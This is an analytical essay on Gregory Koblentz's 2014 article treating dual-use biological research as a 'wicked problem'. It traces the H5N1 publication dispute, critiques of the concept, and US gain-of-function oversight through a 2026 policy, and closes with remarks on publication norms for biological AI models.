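# Gregory Koblentz's "Dual-Use Research as a Wicked Problem" and its lessons for AI publication norms

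## The bird flu dispute and the idea of a wicked problem

*Dual-Use Research as a Wicked Problem* (2014) is a short opinion article about dual-use research, which can both help and harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, published it in *Frontiers in Public Health* two years after a dispute over whether journals should print two papers on bird flu. He argues that dual-use research poses a "wicked" problem, a term from planning theory for problems that people can manage but never solve, and that the parties would do better to talk and collaborate than to struggle for control. AI developers face a related choice whenever they decide whether to publish a result or release a model.

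### Dual-use research and the board that reviews it

For most of the late twentieth century, American biologists had little reason to think about weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and an international treaty banned them in the 1970s. Physicists, by contrast, had worked on government weapons programmes more or less continuously since the Second World War. But according to the National Academies' 2017 consensus report, *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, concern about biology began in early 2001, when researchers in Australia described a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but some readers feared that the same approach would work on smallpox, which does. That autumn, someone posted anthrax spores to members of Congress and the media.

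In arms control, "dual use" originally meant civilian technology with military applications. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink Report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink, extended the term to biology and terrorism. The report described the dilemma that a technique biologists develop for "human betterment" may serve a bioterrorist equally well. Dual-use research, in this sense, is research done for a good purpose whose results could also be used to cause harm.

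The Fink committee wanted scientists to think about misuse at the start of a project. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, its authors have usually shared much of the content by talking to colleagues and presenting early results at meetings. The committee still saw a use for a check at publication, since a journal spreads results more widely than any conference, but it wanted scientists to run that check voluntarily, without formal regulation.

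In response to the report, the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which first met in June 2005. Its charter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, covers "biological research with legitimate scientific purpose that may be misused" to threaten public health or national security. Almost any work on how a pathogen causes disease could help someone make a worse one, so NSABB defined a narrower category called dual-use research of concern (DURC). This is life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The bird flu dispute was partly about whether the research could be directly misapplied.

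NSABB could only advise. In 2005 it approved a paper on the reconstructed virus of the 1918 influenza pandemic and suggested changes to the text, but *Science* published the paper without them. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, later wrote that journals should listen carefully to officials, but that officials cannot order a journal to drop a paper because they find it sensitive. If a result is that dangerous, he wrote, the government should classify it. The board reviewed six manuscripts in all between 2005 and 2012. According to the National Academies committee, some people took this as a sign that the problem is small, while others took it as a sign that nobody is catching the dangerous work.

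Because no legal power applied, the decision depended on publication norms, which are a field's shared expectations about what results, code, data and models to make public, when and to whom. Biology's norms were poorly developed. In 2003 a group of leading journal editors had said that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit, and should then change or reject it, but they gave no test for recognising such a paper. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reported a survey of life-science journals in which only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term.

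### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of avian influenza that rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them. Around 60% of people with confirmed infections had died, though this probably overstates the danger because the count excludes people with mild illness who never see a doctor. Until 2011, virologists did not know whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals.

That autumn two teams submitted papers with the answer, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands to *Science* and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had funded both. Each team had produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Experiments like these, which give an organism a new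 or stronger property, are called gain-of-function research. The government asked NSABB what to do with the manuscripts.

All 23 board members voted to withhold the details. NIH published the board's advice on 20 December 2011 in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*. The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out anything that would let someone repeat the experiments. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, explained in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous." The recommendation was not binding. NIH added that the government was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, and *Science* would cooperate only if it saw a written plan for doing so.

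On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered work likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments on the viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Eleven days later, members of NSABB defended their recommendation in an essay reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and admitted that the precedent might do harm. They compared their position with that of physicists in the 1940s and that of the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and drew up safety rules for the new technique of recombinant DNA after pausing their own experiments.

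The World Health Organization (WHO) then called a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Its 22 participants read the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security and opposed redaction. They noted that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. No one had a way to send the details to the right laboratories in many countries while keeping them confidential. The group preferred full publication, after the public had been prepared for it and the safety questions reviewed. This consensus may deserve limited weight, because several participants were directly involved in the work or its publication, and the organisers had asked the group to set aside the wider social questions and find a practical solution.

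In late March the US government gave NSABB revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. This time the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NIH and the health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

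People involved gave different reasons for the reversal. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority wrote that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction could not work because there was no good international channel for the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". These reasons can both be true, but if Berns was right, part of the case for publishing was that the board could not redact the details and share them selectively, which left a choice between printing everything and printing very little. The board asked the government to build a secure channel quickly because it expected a future paper to need one.

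### The case on each side

Supporters of publication argued mainly that it would benefit public health. If health officials know which changes help the virus spread between mammals, they can look for them in samples from birds and pigs, judge which strains are most worrying, and choose vaccine stocks accordingly. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, called the transmission studies "essential for pandemic preparedness". NSABB's majority wrote only that the data "may" improve surveillance and that researchers still had to test the idea. It gave at least as much attention to diplomacy, warning that countries with H5N1 outbreaks might cooperate less if the United States appeared to withhold results of value to them.

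The six dissenters reached the opposite conclusion from the same revised manuscript. They considered Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling", and the modified virus appeared to them about as dangerous as its parent. They also doubted the benefits. The virus might evolve differently in the wild, so the laboratory's mutations could draw attention away from the ones that mattered, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a transmissible strain before it spread.

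Some critics objected to the experiments themselves. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, thought nobody should have done them, and warned that a serious accident with an engineered pathogen would bring a harsh public reaction against biomedical research as a whole. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had worked on the Fink Report, told Holtcamp that a debate in New York was "as hostile a meeting as I can ever recall".

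### What makes a problem wicked

Koblentz took the episode as evidence that dual-use research is a wicked problem, a kind of problem that the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber described in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). Rittel and Webber thought that planners of the time were wrong to hope that scientific method could settle matters such as poverty and urban development. Science and engineering work well on "tame" problems, such as a chess puzzle or an equation, where everyone agrees on the task and can tell when it is finished. Problems of social policy seldom meet either condition. Rittel and Webber called them wicked, meaning that they resist solution, and listed ten properties that set them apart, four of which closely fit the H5N1 dispute.

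A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. The parties disagree about what is wrong, and each description of the problem implies a different remedy. In December 2011, NSABB saw the danger as instructions reaching the wrong hands, so its remedy was to cut the instructions. Ebright objected to the existence of the viruses, and editing the papers would not prevent a laboratory leak. In a statement of 30 December, which the National Academies also reprint, WHO officials feared that the research could undermine an agreement WHO's member states had reached in May 2011, after years of hard negotiation, on sharing influenza viruses and the benefits of studying them. That concern hardly figured in the American debate. Redaction does not address it and may make it worse, since the countries that supply the viruses would see others withhold the findings.

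Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when the game is over, whereas people working on a wicked problem stop, as Koblentz puts it, when they "run out of time, money, or energy". The researchers' pause is an example. They planned it for 60 days, but it lasted about a year. In the autumn of 2012, Fouchier and colleagues wrote that the safety conditions for resuming work had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. When the scientists ended the pause in January 2013, they said much the same about its aims, according to *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, a report from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota. They judged that they had waited long enough, though they had not reached an end point that everyone recognised.

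Answers to a wicked problem are better or worse rather than true or false. The 12-to-6 split was partly over a factual question, whether Fouchier's virus was both lethal and airborne, which more data could settle. Even with that settled, the members would still have had to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a modest and uncertain gain in surveillance, and no experiment can determine how much weight each deserves. Later events do little to show whether publication was the right choice. The National Academies committee found no public report of a serious biosecurity incident in the United States between the anthrax letters and 2017, but that record is consistent both with publication being safe and with it being a reckless risk that happened to cause no harm.

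The last of the four properties is that every attempt at a solution counts, because nobody can try one and then take it back. A journal cannot unpublish a method once laboratories around the world have read it. An editor can publish withheld details later, but by then surveillance teams have worked for months without the data, and foreign partners will remember that the United States kept results from them. NSABB reversed its unanimous vote of December 2011 within four months, but the vote had already drawn worldwide attention to two papers that might otherwise have interested mainly virologists, and had alerted anyone looking for dangerous research to them.

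## What Koblentz argued, and how well the argument holds

Koblentz discusses how people should make decisions about dual-use research, but says very little about what they should decide. He argues that the problem is wicked, sorts the ways of managing wicked problems by who holds power, and recommends one of them, collaboration.

### Why he calls the problem wicked

Koblentz puts most of the weight on the people involved and does not go through Rittel and Webber's ten properties. Scientists, publishers, security officials and public health officials come from different professions and want different things, so they describe the problem differently. Without an agreed description, nobody can follow the usual steps of defining the problem, gathering data and then choosing a solution. People also join the dispute, leave it or change their minds, while budgets and politics change too. A decision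 in one field has side effects in others, which gives more people a stake. He sums up such problems as "ambiguous, fluid, complex, political, and frustrating as hell", quoting his main source, Roberts's *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution* (2000).

His evidence that dual-use research is a wicked problem is thin. He writes that it has "all of the signs" and supports this with one passage by two congressional researchers. They observed that the H5N1 debate involved security, science, health, export and international policy all at once, and that serving one set of priorities might damage another. The passage is good evidence of side effects but weaker evidence that the parties could not agree on what the problem was, although there is plenty of evidence for that elsewhere in the H5N1 dispute.

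### Two questions about power

Roberts, a scholar of public management, calls a problem wicked if people disagree about both the problem and its solution. To choose a strategy for a wicked problem, she first asks whether power is dispersed among the parties. If only a few hold power, they can use an authoritative strategy. If many hold it, she asks whether they are struggling over it. A struggle calls for a competitive strategy, but otherwise they can use a collaborative one. Koblentz combines the same two questions about power in a two-by-two table, which gives him four coping strategies instead of three.

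| Strategy | Who holds power? | Do the parties fight over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | A few | No |
| Hegemonic | A few | Yes |
| Competitive | Many | Yes |
| Collaborative | Many | No |

The hegemonic strategy is therefore Koblentz's own addition, though he does not say so. It is useful because deferring to a panel of experts is different from losing to a legislature. But Roberts called authoritative strategies "taming strategies", partly as a warning about experts. Koblentz uses "tame" only for the hegemonic strategy, so his version is less critical of expert panels. Roberts expanded her list to six strategies in a later conference paper, *Wicked Problem Territory and the Design Strategy* (2018). None is called hegemonic, but one way to carry out her separate taming strategy is to exclude people who disagree, which is close to Koblentz's hegemonic strategy.

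As Roberts defines an authoritative strategy, the other parties let a small group of experts define and solve the problem, and agree to abide by what they decide. This is quick, and people tend to regard the result as objective and therefore legitimate, but the experts may still be wrong or take too narrow a view. In Roberts's example, government analysts estimated how many people a plant's arsenic emissions would kill in Tacoma, Washington. Residents pointed out that the model rested on mistaken assumptions about the terrain, and the analysts had also left out the jobs the town stood to lose. Koblentz's example is the George W. Bush administration, which turned to the National Academy of Sciences for advice and then created NSABB. But the journals never agreed to abide by the experts' decisions, as Roberts's definition requires. The editor of *Science* held that officials could not order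 a journal to drop a paper because they found it sensitive.

A hegemonic strategy is "problem-solving by decree", in which one party is strong enough to impose its own definition and solution and shut the others out. This is also fast, but Koblentz thinks it more likely to tame a wicked problem than to solve it. His example is a law that Congress passed in late 2004. Advances in gene synthesis had raised fears that someone could build the smallpox virus, variola, from scratch, and Congress made doing so a crime. The law defined variola as any virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of the variola major strain with more than 85% of the variola gene sequence. Scientists objected that this might cripple research on vaccines, because variola is closely related to the other orthopoxviruses, including the virus used in smallpox vaccine. They had reason to worry about the wording,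 because the penalties, according to a later Justice Department opinion, are fines of up to $2 million and 25 years to life in prison.

Koblentz's account ends there. NSABB later recommended that Congress repeal the law, according to Aftergood's *New Light on the Office of Legal Counsel* (2008). Congress did not, but the Justice Department's lawyers interpreted the law in a way that removed the difficulty. So the scientists got much of what they wanted, with support from the board that Koblentz uses to illustrate the authoritative strategy. It is also doubtful that anyone was contesting Congress's power when it acted, since the news report he cites is titled "Unnoticed amendment bans synthesis of smallpox virus".

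In a competitive strategy, power is dispersed and each party assumes another's gain is its own loss. Koblentz calls this the default in American politics. It can produce new ideas, because each side has to win people over, and it stops any one side from holding power for long. But it also tends towards stalemate, as in a fight Roberts describes over dredging the Port of Oakland, which lasted for years while the Port of Los Angeles took the business. For Koblentz, the H5N1 dispute marked a shift from the authoritative strategy to this one, as the argument spread from NSABB to the WHO, politicians, publishers and influenza researchers. He quotes Anthony Fauci, who then ran NIH's infectious disease institute, telling flu researchers that they could "no longer be the only players in the discussion". The government also took away NSABB's authority to review experiments, and when Koblentz was writing,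 the board had not met since late 2012. The shift was less complete than he suggests, because the deadlock over the two papers lasted only a few months and ended when officials accepted the vote of an expert board.

### The case for collaboration

Koblentz prefers the collaborative strategy, in which the parties look for results that benefit all of them. He suggests making it more attractive through repeated dealings, which build trust, or by linking unrelated issues, so that a party that gives way on one gains on another. The WHO's 2011 agreement on sharing viruses and benefits is a fair example of such linking, though Koblentz does not use it. Collaboration requires more meetings and slows decisions, and much of what each party knows comes from its own practice and is hard to explain to outsiders. But the resulting policies may last longer because more people accept them.

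Koblentz gave no example of successful collaboration on dual-use research. He expected people to come to it late, after learning the drawbacks of the alternatives, and borrowed Roberts's remark that they "have to fail into collaboration". By 2014 he thought the period of relying on experts had ended. Scientists despised political contests and feared that ill-informed politicians would impose drastic measures, which gave them a motive to try something else. He admitted that it was unclear what would come next.

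Koblentz's practical advice is to use intensive dialogue and a collaborative capacity builder. In intensive dialogue, the parties talk to build a shared understanding of the problem and a shared commitment to dealing with it, not to bargain or make decisions. The capacity builder is a trusted person or body that helps the parties share knowledge and keep working together. Koblentz doesn't name a candidate for this role, which might go to a person or body with legal authority, expertise that the others value, or a reputation as an honest broker.

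Roberts does offer a case, a United Nations project on aid to Afghanistan in the late 1990s. More than 80 people from UN agencies, donor countries and aid organisations attended a workshop, listed 247 issues and chose 14 to work on. A team of experts was then supposed to turn the results into a common framework, but could not agree on what a framework was. At last report, policy makers had still not approved the document. But the aid organisations kept meeting for the next year and agreed on a joint board to oversee programmes in five regions. Roberts designed and ran the workshop, so she is not a neutral judge, though she is frank about what went wrong. The participants moved the most divisive issue, gender policy, into informal talks over lunch and in the evenings. They could do this because they had so much else to agree on. The parties to a dispute over whether to publish a particular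 paper would have much less left to discuss if they set the hard question aside.

### Is this "layered, adaptive oversight"?

Koblentz doesn't use the words "layered" or "adaptive", though some summaries present the article as a call for layered, adaptive oversight. "Adaptive" is a reasonable description, since he expects the parties to keep returning to a problem that keeps changing. "Layered" is harder to justify, because it usually means several safeguards at different points, so that one may catch what another misses, and he proposes no set of safeguards. He also gives no rule for handling a manuscript, so an editor considering Fouchier's paper would learn from him to talk to the other parties, but not whether to print the methods.

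The layered idea does appear in the same journal collection, in an article published a week later. Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or Requirements*, describes a "web of prevention", a phrase she credits to the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2002. The phrase means a coordinated strategy involving the many communities that can help prevent biological attacks. Husbands wants to combine legal, regulatory and policy measures with an appeal to scientists' professional norms, so that scientists think about what they should do as well as what the law requires.

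The two proposals can be combined, but they require different levels of agreement. A funder can screen grant proposals, a laboratory can follow safety rules and a journal can check manuscripts even if the three don't agree on the main danger. The collaboration Koblentz proposes requires them to reach a shared view of that danger.

### Dialogue when power is contested

That dependence is a problem within his own scheme, because his table matches collaboration with parties who are not fighting over power, and by his account these parties had been fighting over it since 2011. He would have to answer that dialogue can move them from competition to collaboration, because how hard people fight depends partly on what they think they could lose. This is plausible, and his remarks about trust and linked issues suggest it, but he gives no evidence that it has happened in this field.

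The evidence on collaboration from other fields is not very encouraging. In *Coping, taming or solving*, Daviter (2017) reviewed research on wicked problems and found repeated warnings that collaboration is slow, prone to conflict and dependent on trust that is hard to build. When Sweden gave local stakeholders a larger role in managing wildlife, for example, researchers found that the quality of the discussion got worse. Roberts also warns that dialogue can turn into debate and then into long conflict, which may leave the parties further apart than they began. Wildlife management is very different from virology, so these findings are only a reason for caution.

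Dual-use research also poses a particular problem for collaboration. Parties have a reason to keep talking when none of them can get what it wants alone, but a laboratory with a finished result and a willing journal can publish, and then there is nothing left to discuss. Someone has to hold the paper back during the talks, which takes either power or unusual restraint, such as the influenza researchers showed when they paused their experiments. Koblentz allows that a collaborative capacity builder might have legal authority. But a builder who can compel the others has concentrated power, which is no longer collaboration by the classification in his own table.

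Daviter describes a less ambitious approach, in which separate bodies each handle part of the problem without first agreeing on a common view. Their work overlaps somewhat, and they correct mistakes as they find them. This is closer to layered, adaptive oversight than anything in Koblentz's article. Daviter acknowledges that relying on later correction may be unwise when mistakes are irreversible. This is a weakness here because publication usually can't be undone.

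### Acceptance and the right answer

Koblentz writes that "getting the right answer is not as important as" having the parties accept whatever solution emerges. There is a good case for this. No authority can make every laboratory in the world obey, so a rule that researchers reject may protect very few people. And where the parties disagree about values, it is not clear that a right answer exists.

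Still, part of the H5N1 dispute was factual. If everyone involved had wrongly agreed that Fouchier's virus was harmless, their agreement would have protected nobody. A pandemic can reach anyone, but the people who discuss dual-use research are mainly scientists, editors and officials, so most of the harm would have fallen on people who had no part in the discussion. John Alford and Brian Head, whose 2017 article on degrees of wickedness ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021) summarises, warn that very powerful parties can overwhelm weaker ones. People absent from the discussion are weaker still. Roberts advises getting "the whole system in the room", but in her 2018 paper she wonders how big the room would have to be, and for a pandemic it would have to hold more or less everyone.

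Koblentz could reply that he wants a wider circle of participants, and that public health officials can speak for those who are missing. This helps only if the officials can block a bad agreement. Another way to protect absent people is to put the burden of proof on researchers. According to *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology*, the German Ethics Council did this when it advised that the precautionary principle should mainly govern DURC. Researchers then have to show that they should do the work and that they are doing it responsibly. But this may also stop research that would have helped the same people.

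Koblentz has not always put acceptance first. In January 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta published a paper on how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not threaten humans, from DNA they had ordered by mail. Fortune (2018) reported that he wrote to the journal that publication "crosses a red line in the field of biosecurity". Saying that publication crosses a red line means it is wrong whether or not the researchers or the journal agree. He could hold both positions if dialogue is for deciding cases that do not cross a red line, but the 2014 article does not draw one.

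### Is "wicked" a useful word?

Some scholars think the whole category of wicked problems is a mistake. Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, call the term "nothing more than a dramatic label". They argue that Rittel and Webber compared social problems with a caricature of science, since natural scientists also face questions that are hard to define and answers that are hard to test. They find the ten properties so vague that either every social problem is wicked or almost none is, depending on how strictly one reads them. Policy experts surveyed for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* saw few problems, if any, with all the properties. Noordegraaf, Douglas and colleagues (2019), in *Weaknesses of wickedness*, suggest that the idea is popular anyway because it connects uncertain, political problems with hopeful strategies for building networks and trust. Koblentz's article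 makes the same connection.

This criticism weakens one step of his argument. If nearly every political problem is wicked, the wickedness of dual-use research is no special reason to choose collaboration. The table is still usable, because one can ask who holds power and who disputes it without calling the problem wicked. The label is also still somewhat useful as a warning against waiting for more data to settle the dispute. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017), which examines climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing, reaches a similar conclusion about disputes in which science is central. Roberts, in her 2018 paper, agrees with the critics that people use the term inconsistently, but she would rather refine it than drop it.

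Alford and Head propose that problems are wicked to different degrees, depending on how well decision-makers understand the problem and its solution, and how far knowledge and interests are divided among the parties. By these criteria, some parts of the H5N1 dispute are more wicked than others, which a single label for the whole dispute obscures. Preventing leaks from a ferret laboratory may be technically hard, but nearly everyone wants to prevent them. Deciding how much risk of misuse to accept for better surveillance is much more wicked, because the parties disagree about both the facts and the values.

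Turnbull and Hoppe, in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), reject the concept outright. They attribute the difficulty to the political distance between the people asking about a problem, and say practitioners make progress by breaking off smaller questions that they can partly answer. For instance, the parties to the H5N1 dispute might have agreed on who could receive the missing methods without agreeing on whether anyone should have done the experiments. This seems more practical than waiting for a shared vision. Koblentz could fairly object that it is a form of taming, and that the larger question will arise again with the next paper.

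### Published knowledge and hands-on skill

A separate objection is that the debate pays too much attention to papers. Earlier dual-use policies tried to control materials and technologies, for example through export controls. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, the Fink Report helped move the focus to research itself, and people now usually locate the danger in a "piece" of research that somebody might misuse. But a paper does not contain all the skill needed to repeat the experiment. Biologists learn at the bench, often from a colleague, how to grow a virus and how to tell that an experiment is going wrong. If that skill is the main obstacle, publishing the methods helps an amateur less than NSABB feared. The WHO's panel had also noted that removing the methods does little to stop an expert.

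Koblentz notes that knowledge gained from practice is hard for scientists and officials to share with one another, but he does not consider that a terrorist trying to follow a published method would have the same difficulty.

The best reply is that the need for skill slows people down but does not stop all of them. A rogue scientist, one of the dangers Koblentz mentions, already has the skill, and a published method may save them many failed attempts. People can also buy some of what they once had to make, as the Alberta team did with its DNA. Those were trained researchers, though, so their success does not show that an amateur could do the same. The objection also does not apply to accidents, since the people best able to make a dangerous virus are those already working with it.

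## Oversight of biology since 2014

Koblentz argued in August 2014 that dual-use research is a wicked problem. If he is right, no oversight rule should settle the matter for long. The US government has since adopted five successive measures on the riskiest experiments, which provide a rough test of the idea.

### The funding pause and the review that followed

The first measure came on 17 October 2014, two months after the article, when the White House and the health department stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. They asked researchers who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. That summer, staff at a federal laboratory had mishandled live anthrax, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In published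 statements, the Cambridge Working Group had called for curtailing experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens, and Scientists for Science had replied that laboratories could do such work safely.

The rival statements fit Koblentz's competitive strategy, and the pause fits his hegemonic one, since the funders imposed it on researchers who objected. The government then went back to experts, and NSABB studied the question until May 2016 with the help of a commissioned risk-benefit analysis and two public symposia at the National Academies. It concluded only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra review before funding. The health department adopted a review framework along these lines in December 2017, and NIH ended the pause.

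Under the framework, a committee of officials reviewed proposals likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous and advised the agency funding the work. This was an authoritative strategy, but the department made it hard to trust the experts. It did not name them, and few projects reached them. The public learned from a 2019 news report that they had approved new H5N1 work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

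NSABB began discussing reforms in January 2020 but put them aside so that members could work on the covid-19 pandemic, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023). Covid kills a small fraction of those it infects but spreads so easily that it did enormous damage. The board's draft therefore proposed extending review beyond pathogens with high fatality rates (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

The White House science office issued the resulting policy in May 2024, bringing DURC and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" under one set of rules for federally funded research. The policy would require special review for more experiments than before but was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the H5N1 papers, gave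 the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. The policy was still an authoritative strategy because officials made the final decision, but critics such as Lipsitch had sent the board comments on its draft and got some of what they wanted.

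Research institutions had a year to prepare for the new rules, which were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace them.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. Ebright, the critic of the H5N1 experiments, called the order a "major step", but other opponents of such research wanted an immediate ban, according to Reason (2025). In July 2025, NIH announced that it was suspending funding for 40 experiments. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts thought the order's wording was so vague that it could stop fairly safe studies with large benefits, while Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. The strategy was again hegemonic, because the president had imposed the order on a divided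 field.

Officials had 120 days to write the replacement policy and took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. It also bans funding for life-science research in "countries of concern" or with listed foreign institutions and people. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research.

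Researchers must now state in writing whether a proposed project is dangerous gain-of-function research or might become it. If it might, they and a committee at their institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent that. A single independent review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. A researcher whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research anyway must stop work and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and its eligibility for more for up to five years.

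The ban covers only experiments that have a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and that also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". According to a note, the possible benefit of some research to medical countermeasures should be weighed against those consequences. Reviewers therefore still face the judgement that split NSABB in 2012, but they now make it when deciding whether the ban applies. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the broad definitions would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down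 ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Oversight of publication, the issue that started the H5N1 dispute, has changed little. The U.S. Government policy suggests, but doesn't require, that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous work. A project's safety plan can require researchers to alert a publisher before they submit. Otherwise, editors still decide whether to publish, much as they did in 2011.

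This policy is the current rule, but the government has been slow to put it into practice. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had flagged would stay paused until the agency issued its own guidance and the review body existed. The guidance was due in mid-November 2026, when Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still showed the projects as paused and the guidance as pending. The strategy is partly hegemonic, because the White House decided what to ban, and partly authoritative, because experts will decide what the ban covers.

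### What lasted and what did not

The record since 2014 supports Koblentz's claim that solutions are never final. The pause lasted three years, and the review framework lasted longer but satisfied few of its critics. A day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, the president ordered officials to replace it. The July 2026 policy itself requires a review at least every four years.

But rules can also change for ordinary reasons. A pandemic and a change of president would probably have unsettled the oversight of a much tamer problem. And not all of the rules have changed. The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are almost word for word the seven that the government listed in its first DURC policy, in March 2012, although that policy applied them to only 15 agents and toxins. Officials have agreed for fourteen years on which outcomes make an experiment worrying, but they have changed their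 minds about which pathogens to include, who should review the work, and whether anyone should do it at all. This mix of stability and change fits Alford and Head's idea that problems are wicked to different degrees.

There is much less evidence about collaboration, because nobody has really tried it. The symposia of 2014 to 2016 brought the opposing camps together, but their purpose was to inform a board that would advise the government. NIH came closer with a separate reform of laboratory safety rules, which it began in September 2025. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency held six regional listening sessions, met smaller groups and took comments online before it published a draft, and then asked for comments on the draft. This is a serious effort to consult people, but participants at a listening session talk to the agency, whereas Koblentz wanted the parties to talk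 to each other. Laboratory safety is also a less divisive subject than misuse.

Collaboration has not failed, but people have not "failed into" it as predicted either. Each of the other strategies has disappointed somebody since 2014, and people have usually responded by seeking more control over the decision. In Senate testimony, Carrie Wolinetz (2024) gave a more favorable account of this history, describing US oversight as evolving in real time as new threats emerged. Her description reasonably fits the steps up to 2024, most of which built on the one before, but it is harder to apply to the 2025 order.

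### Koblentz after 2014

In his later articles, Koblentz is more concerned with stopping bad projects than with dialogue. In *Health Security* in 2017, he argued that the main danger of the Alberta horsepox project was that such work would become routine. Laboratories that learned to synthesise harmless relatives of smallpox for good reasons would also have the skill to make smallpox. This partly answers the objection that a paper cannot teach hands-on skill, because the skill spreads as more laboratories take up the technique. In *mSphere* the next year, he judged the scientific case for the project weak and the commercial case weaker, and questioned whether a private company should have sponsored it without proper oversight. The 2026 policy would leave this gap in oversight, since it only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures.

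In 2021 Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London surveyed the 23 countries that had or were building laboratories for the deadliest pathogens, and found national policies on dual-use research in only three. An American ban on funding does not cover privately funded work in the other 20. None of these pieces deals with AI.

### From papers to models and data

A paper like Fouchier's describes what one team did to one virus. A biological AI model, trained on data such as protein or genome sequences, can suggest changes that nobody has made yet, and users can apply it to many viruses. Besides deciding whether to publish their methods, its developers can release the paper but withhold the code, the trained parameters or the training data, and each choice affects how much the others achieve.

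In 2022, NSABB was already discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. Four years later, the federal ban barely restricts such software. It applies once a researcher plans to make or modify a dangerous agent, including one designed on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that purely computational work, even designing new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The White House will convene a group to monitor the field. One argument for the exemption is that a design on a computer cannot leak from a laboratory and infect anyone. But publishing the design raises the same concern about information as NSABB's first objection to the H5N1 papers.

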